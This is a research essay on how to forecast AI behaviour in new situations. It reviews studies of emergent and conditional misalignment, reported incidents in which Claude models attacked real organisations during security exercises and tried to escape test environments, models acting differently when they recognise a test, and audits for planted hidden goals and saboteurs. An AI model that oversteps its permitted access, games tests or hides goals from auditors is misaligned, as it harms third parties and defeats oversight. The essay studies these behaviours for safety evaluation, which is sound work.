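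In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but no warning about them. On new coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as anyone extending the training pattern would have predicted. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

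A predictor that copied only the training examples would have given no reason to expect this. Inferring a goal would not have helped much either, since Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A malicious character fits the results better. But careless programmers also write insecure code, so someone thinking about characters in advance might have expected the model to be incompetent at everything.

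The idea that language models simulate characters goes back to at least 2022, but Marks and colleagues published their version in February 2026, a year after Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues also use it to explain other known results. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The persona account can explain this as the model adopting a 19th-century character.

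Marks and colleagues also make some predictions that could fail. Training a model to keep its instructions secret by saying that it doesn't know them should make it more willing to lie in general, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text should make the Assistant behave better, and they cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues that found this effect. Their account predicts the direction of such changes but not their size, so Betley and colleagues could not have used it to predict whether misaligned answers would appear 2% or 50% of the time.

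### When the change depends on context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can seem unaffected by harmful training until a prompt resembles the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

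They found the same pattern after training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when GPT-4o was prompted to format its answers as Python code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect.

One of the main arguments for the persona account is that training on insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned when the training prompts had asked for such code. These results weaken that argument. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after it was trained on prompts requesting insecure code for teaching purposes, and it gave misaligned answers when the question resembled those prompts. In related experiments, prompts similar in form to the training prompts could trigger misalignment even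 when they meant the opposite.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" as well as general ones. This fits the results, but to forecast behaviour, an evaluator would also have to know which details of a prompt trigger which persona. If the trigger is the format of an answer, the useful part of the forecast is the link between that format and the change in behaviour, which an input–output model could also learn. Running the model isn't enough, because an evaluator who never mentions fishing would find nothing wrong with the recipe model.

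In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This result may be difficult for the persona account to explain, because it is hard to see what a model could infer from those numbers about the character of whoever wrote them.

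Marks and colleagues also discuss what else, besides the Assistant's character, might drive a model's behaviour. One view is that the network only simulates characters and has no aims of its own, and another is that it has aims that could override the Assistant's. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to toss a coin to decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked, and had the model continue the user's words instead of writing the Assistant's reply. In its continuations, the coin favoured the preferred task 88% of the time and the other task 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the same network showed no such bias in similar tests. Someone who knew the Assistant's preferences could therefore have predicted the result only if they expected those preferences to affect text outside the Assistant's own lines.

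Marks and colleagues attribute some other surprises to the limits of the network. They argue that when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network is trying to portray a competent assistant and failing. This may well be true, but the account is very difficult to refute if a forecaster can decide after each surprise whether to blame the character or the network.

### The cybersecurity test incidents

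In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that outside systems then installed.

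The simplest goal-based forecast is that a model will keep looking for the secret by any available route. This fits much of what happened. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

But we can't use this forecast to predict when a model will stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit. The command failed, and the model tried seven more times before the run ended. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the system was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Like the observer who had never seen the mouse risk a shock for its cheese, someone who knew only the assigned goal could not have known what else would affect the models' choices.

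Anthropic investigated this by editing the records of the incidents and rerunning the models from chosen points. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In reruns of the original record, it went on to access the company's system about 69% of the time. When evidence that the company was real was added, the rate was almost the same, at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. A forecaster would therefore have needed to know that this model's behaviour depended much more on permission than on whether the target was real.

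Mythos 5 responded differently. At one point in its run, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

It is also unclear what beliefs a goal-based model should attribute to Mythos 5. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same evidence one piece at a time to new copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. A forecast based on what Mythos 5 could recognise would have differed from one based on what it wrote during the task.

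The models also tended to continue whatever they had been doing. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder of the limits of the exercise, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An input–output model could include this tendency without referring to goals, while a goal-based model would need an extra term for it, like the one Abels and colleagues used for players that repeat their previous move.

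A persona account could have supported opposite forecasts, because two different characters fit the instructions. A helpful and ethical assistant should stop before harming strangers, while a keen contestant who thinks that everything on the screen belongs to the game should carry on. The account gives no basis for choosing between them. In later simulations of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. This fits the contestant, but Anthropic learned it after the incidents.

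### What earlier tests had shown

Earlier test results could have led a forecaster to expect some recklessness and self-serving reasoning. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business, and that Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details without permission. But Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no sign of anything this severe. None of those tests had included a security exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution.

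The tests also failed to show how much one training decision mattered. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of breaking a rule. The version that skipped these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the version without the practice because employees found it more useful. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

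After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to test for similar behaviour. In one, the model had to complete a security exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted limits. In another, it had a software task that it could not finish without trying to get out of its test environment. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the first simulation or tried to get out in the second.

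| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted escape in the software task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two simulations is zero, so the results of one could not have been used to rank the models in the other. If both simulations measured a single trait of recklessness, models that did badly in one should tend to do badly in the other, as Mythos 5 did. However, eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic cautions that the order may depend on details of the automated tester.

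Knowing how a model was trained was more informative in a third simulation, which was based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

All of these tests share the realism problem. In the security exercise, newer models caused severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results may therefore overestimate how often these models would cause such harm when they recognised that they were on the real internet. The results could also underestimate the risk from a model that would mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

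### Reading beliefs and goals into transcripts

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within two months. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

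Christopher Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this kind of interpretation in their 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing unwanted goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

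One answer to this criticism is that an anecdote can suggest a hypothesis for a controlled experiment. Anthropic's July explanation implied that Mythos 5 would stop if it saw better evidence that the internet was real. Tests with edited records showed that this prediction failed for most kinds of evidence, which a single transcript could not have shown.

Marks and colleagues offer a different defence of describing AI systems in human terms. If the network represents the Assistant's beliefs and wishes, an observer who understands them should be able to predict what the Assistant will do. For instance, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful questions, the observer can predict that it won't want its developer to retrain it to answer them. This is a reason to expect such predictions to work, but they need as much testing as any others.

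Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model doesn't remove the need to study its behaviour. Researchers often look for beliefs with probes trained to tell whether a statement is true. One probe worked on ordinary statements but failed on statements containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Even a probe that worked on every statement might not distinguish a belief from an *acceptance*, which is something an agent treats as true for a particular purpose. For example, a lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it.

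Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake, so philosophers distinguish them by changing the circumstances. Friedman and Duede therefore propose studying AI systems in many realistic situations that differ in both evidence and stakes, and combining these tests with internal measurements.

When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5's run to ask whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. It did so 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. The evidence about the internet was the same in both cases, which suggests that the answers did not simply report a fixed belief. An attitude closer to acceptance, adopted for the task, might predict the model's behaviour better, but Anthropic's experiments did not test this.

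None of these studies scored both kinds of forecast on the same deployed system. Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with past rates and difficult prompts, but not with predictions from an inferred goal or character. Anthropic tested explanations of its incidents only after the incidents had happened. It is therefore unclear whether someone who knew a model's apparent goals or character could have corrected any of the replay forecasts, such as the one that underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

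## Designing evaluations that forecast behaviour in new situations

To find out which kind of model forecasts better, an evaluator has to have both kinds predict the same system, from the same information, before anyone sees what it does. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Collect one set of records of the system's behaviour and give all of it to every predictor.
2. Build the predictors, then freeze them, including any prompts and settings.
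3. Ask someone who didn't build the predictors to write the new situations. For each one, this person notes what has changed and whether it is new to the system or only to the predictors.
4. Get each predictor's probability for every possible action in every situation, and lodge these forecasts with a third party.
5. Run the system several times in each situation and score the forecasts.
6. Report separate scores for new states, new dynamics, new options and new incentives.

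Separate scores for new states and new options matter because the methods fail in different kinds of situations. A cloned policy that does well in new states may be unable to represent a new option. An average score would depend mostly on how many situations of each kind the evaluator included.

### Which predictors to compare

The comparison needs at least an input–output model, a goal-based model, and a model that uses a script or persona, all with the same information. If the goal-based model gets the developer's account of the training objective, for example, the others should get it too. Otherwise, any advantage it has may come from the extra information.

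The other methods could too easily outperform a weak input–output model. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a network that learned to forecast a small reasoning model's behaviour, including how sensitive the model's answers would be to changes in the question. On a type of question left out of the network's training, its forecasts of this sensitivity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the measured values. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which read the same material without special training, reached 0.46 and 0.32.

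Two other baselines take almost no work. One repeats the rates measured for the previous version of the system, as the no-change forecast did for OpenAI's replayed conversations. The other uses the average behaviour of other models. In an example from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the task was to predict on which subjects Llama-3.3-70B would most often abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. The average for other models had a correlation of 0.37 with the true rates. Llama's own predictions had a correlation of 0.20, even though it was given the exact questions. If a description of a system's goals or character doesn't predict its behaviour better than the average of other models does, the description probably captures little that is specific to that system.

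The evaluator also needs to know how much the description contributes, because a language model used as a predictor can often do well without one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that such predictors could agree closely with a classifier when told only the task and the category names. When a classifier is usually right, a predictor can match its outputs just by answering correctly.

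Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, dealt with this by having the same predictors make each forecast twice, with and without a description. The descriptions were explanations that language models gave for their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictors then had to forecast the model's answer about a similar patient. The measure of improvement is

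NSG = (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, and NSG is 0.25. For the 18 models tested, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

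*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts and found no such benefit. When the researchers trained models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. An evaluator can test an inferred goal or persona in the same way, by comparing predictions made with and without the description.

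### Recording the forecasts first

Dennett noticed that people readily explain away a failed prediction by revising the goal they had inferred. Evaluators can prevent this by recording their forecasts in advance, as long as they also fix the list of candidate goals and the rule for turning a goal into probabilities.

Preregistering an evaluation is most convincing before the system exists, because nobody can then adjust the protocol to fit what the system does. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried out its methods on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered its datasets, 11 configurations, rules for excluding data and thresholds for judging the results. It then ran the registered test on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, and on five later ones.

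*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 forecasts about models that developers had not yet released. One was that Claude Opus 4.8 would score between 6.8 and 8.2 for restraint in giving advice, and the researchers would count a score above 8.5 or below 6.5 as a refutation. They based this forecast on an apparent decline between the two previous versions. Corrected data later showed that the score had risen, to 8.44, but the researchers left the forecast unchanged. Because they had also recorded their reason, readers can see that the reason was mistaken even if the score falls within the predicted range.

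The example also has two weaknesses. A score of 8.3 would neither confirm nor refute the forecast, a gap the researchers could have avoided by giving a probability for each range of scores. They registered the forecasts only within their own project, so outsiders have to trust the date.

### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy ignores the difference between 60% and 99% confidence, which may matter a lot to someone deciding whether to release a system. The logarithmic score takes confidence into account. A predictor that gave probability p to the action the system took loses −log₂ p bits.

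Suppose a system makes ten choices between two actions. A predictor that always assigns 50% to each action loses one bit per choice, or 10 bits in total. A goal-based model assigns 95% to the action it favours, so it loses 0.07 bits when it is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong. The table shows the total losses, including those of a version that favours the same actions but assigns them only 75%.

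| Predictor | Favoured action correct 8 times | Favoured action correct 7 times |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Goal-based model, 95% | 9.2 | 13.5 |
| Goal-based model, 75% | 7.3 | 8.9 |

With seven correct answers, the confident model is more accurate than guessing but gives worse forecasts. The cautious version has the same accuracy and beats guessing in both cases. A predictor minimises its expected loss by giving the probabilities it considers correct, so exaggerating its confidence doesn't help.

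Overconfidence also increases the number of situations needed for a comparison. Suppose the action a predictor rates most likely is correct 80% of the time. If the predictor always gives that action a 95% probability, the evaluator needs about 2,000 independent situations before its average advantage over guessing is likely to be twice the standard error. If it gives 80%, about 33 are enough. Running the system a hundred times in one situation gives a precise rate for that situation, but still tests the predictor on only one new case.

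Under logarithmic scoring, a predictor that gives an action zero probability receives an infinite penalty if the system takes that action. This would happen to a policy cloned from records of the system's behaviour the first time the system took an action missing from those records. The evaluator should therefore require every predictor to reserve some probability for new or unlisted actions, and should fix the amount in advance.

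### Situations in which the candidates disagree

While the cheese stayed on the right of the corridor, no number of walks could show whether the goal was the cheese or the right end. With the cheese on the left, an observer who starts at even odds between the two goals can expect to gain 0.47 bits from watching the first step, nearly half of the one bit needed to settle the question.

The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that has always fixed bugs successfully. Its goal may be to produce a working program or only to make the tests pass. Or it may follow a script, editing the file named in the error message until the tests pass.

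| Situation | Wants a working program | Wants the tests to pass | Follows the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| The test expects a wrong answer | Reports the faulty test | Makes the program give the wrong answer | Makes the program give the wrong answer |
| The error message names the wrong file | Edits the right file | Edits the right file | Edits the wrong file |

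The last two situations separate all three candidates only when used together. An evaluator can find such situations by computing each candidate's forecast for many possible tests and choosing the tests where the forecasts differ most. Villin and colleagues automated a similar choice for small simulated environments.

If 90 of 100 tests involve ordinary bugs, a model with the wrong goal can score 90% while getting every informative case wrong. Some ordinary cases are still useful for checking whether the system is competent and whether all the candidates are wrong. If they are, the evaluator can add a new candidate but must test it on new situations.

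A new situation can also differ too much from the recorded ones. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives a comparison of their weights as its explanation. A predictor then has to forecast whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the model's estimate of the bill's weight, so a wrong forecast would not show that the explanation was false. A test of an inferred goal has the same problem if the result also depends on unmeasured beliefs.

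### When the system recognises a test

Situations in which different goals would lead to different behaviour are often contrived. An example is an impossible task with an easy way to cheat. A language model may recognise such a situation as a test and behave differently than it would in deployment. Predicting its deployment behaviour from the test results then requires extrapolating out of distribution, even if the task itself is realistic.

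Suppose a system cheats 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it believes this in half of test runs but only 1% of real tasks, it will cheat in 5.5% of test runs and 9.9% of real tasks. A predictor fitted to the test results could forecast the cheating rate in further tests perfectly and still underestimate the rate in real tasks by nearly half.

Recent models often mention being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given this awareness and the short time available for testing. Chow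 (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

A model may recognise a test without showing it in its answer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. In every model, a probe of the internal activity distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading for a prompt poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. However, the test prompts and real conversations differed in topic and style, which may have helped the probe tell them apart.

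For forecasting, the effect on behaviour matters more than the awareness of being tested itself, and the evidence suggests that this effect varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test without the extra line, the full effect of awareness would be larger than this drop.

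Other findings suggest that recognising a test has a smaller effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues that found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so an evaluator can't infer one from the other.

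Some published measurements combine evaluation awareness with its influence on behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that internal signals of awareness seem connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the score doesn't show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

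A model that knows it is being tested can look less safe as a result. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the evaluators want it to follow every instruction. It would then comply with dangerous requests that it might refuse in real use.

Replaying real tasks makes models less likely to recognise a test, but some still do. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and excluding every task in which either model mentioned a test gave a similar figure of 57%. The tasks in which a model mentioned a test therefore don't explain Astra's lower rate, but it could still be due to Astra recognising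 tests without mentioning them.

An evaluator can register separate forecasts of how a system will behave if it believes it is being tested and if it doesn't. The evaluator can then run the same situation with stronger and weaker signs of a test to see how far the results depend on that belief.

### Audits for planted goals

An evaluator may be able to discover a system's goal by investigating the system directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed using *auditing games* to test whether evaluators can do this. One team trains a model to have a hidden problem, such as a secret goal, and others try to find it.

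Researchers have since had AI agents play the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity found the goal 13% of the time. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

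*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the target model to continue.

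This tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples. Success therefore depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and may be lower for goals that develop in ordinary training.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the same audit might miss a model that conceals its sabotage.

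These results measure how often an auditor can name what researchers planted, not how well the auditor can then predict the model's actions. An auditor who makes ten guesses may have ten different forecasts. Many of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery, are closer to traits than goals. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent did make a small forecast. It used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. However, an input–output model could also have learned this habit from enough examples.

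Auditing games would be a good setting for a proper test because the researchers know which goal they planted in the model. After an audit, the same predictor could forecast the model's actions in situations the auditor never tried, once with the auditor's report, once with a true description of the goal, and once with neither. The accuracy gained by adding the true description would show how much knowing the goal can help, and the accuracy lost by replacing it with the report would show the effect of the auditor's mistakes. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

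### Safety cases and rare actions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument, with separate claims about known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. It lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

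An input–output model can support a claim about how often a system misbehaves under conditions like those in the model's data. Such a claim is useful for known problems in ordinary use, but it needs new evidence if the system gets new tools or permissions.

A goal-based model can support a claim about new conditions if it has already predicted behaviour correctly under similar changes, in cases where rival models made different predictions. It is better at identifying dangers than at ruling them out. If an inferred goal would make a harmful action useful, the evaluator has a reason to test for that action. But failing to find such a goal is weak evidence that the system has none, especially if auditors often miss goals that researchers planted.

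Persona models can support a claim about the direction in which training is likely to change behaviour, but they can't establish that a model behaves the same way in every context. The model trained on poisoned recipes, for example, seemed harmless until someone mentioned fishing. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument about context-dependent misalignment.

One objection to this approach is that the actions that matter most in a safety case are too rare to score. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received only 34 flags at the second-highest level of severity and none at the highest. If the 54,218 tasks were a random sample, finding no cases would imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1 in 18,000, which still allows up to 55 cases in a million tasks. Finding no cases also barely distinguishes between forecasts. A predictor that gave each task a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an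 action would score only 0.7 bits worse in total than one that said 1 in a million.

An evaluator can observe more cases of a harmful action by creating situations in which it is common. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Those numbers are large enough to test a forecast of how much a clear prohibition would change the model's behaviour.

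To turn such a result into a deployment rate, the evaluator also has to estimate how often similar situations will arise and whether the model acts the same way when it thinks they are real. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's actions. Evaluators can get more cases by scoring less serious misbehaviour instead, but this only helps if the less serious kind predicts the serious kind. Eight models ranked in unrelated orders on Anthropic's two simulations of reckless behaviour, so an evaluator would have to check, for each pair of behaviours, whether one predicts the other.
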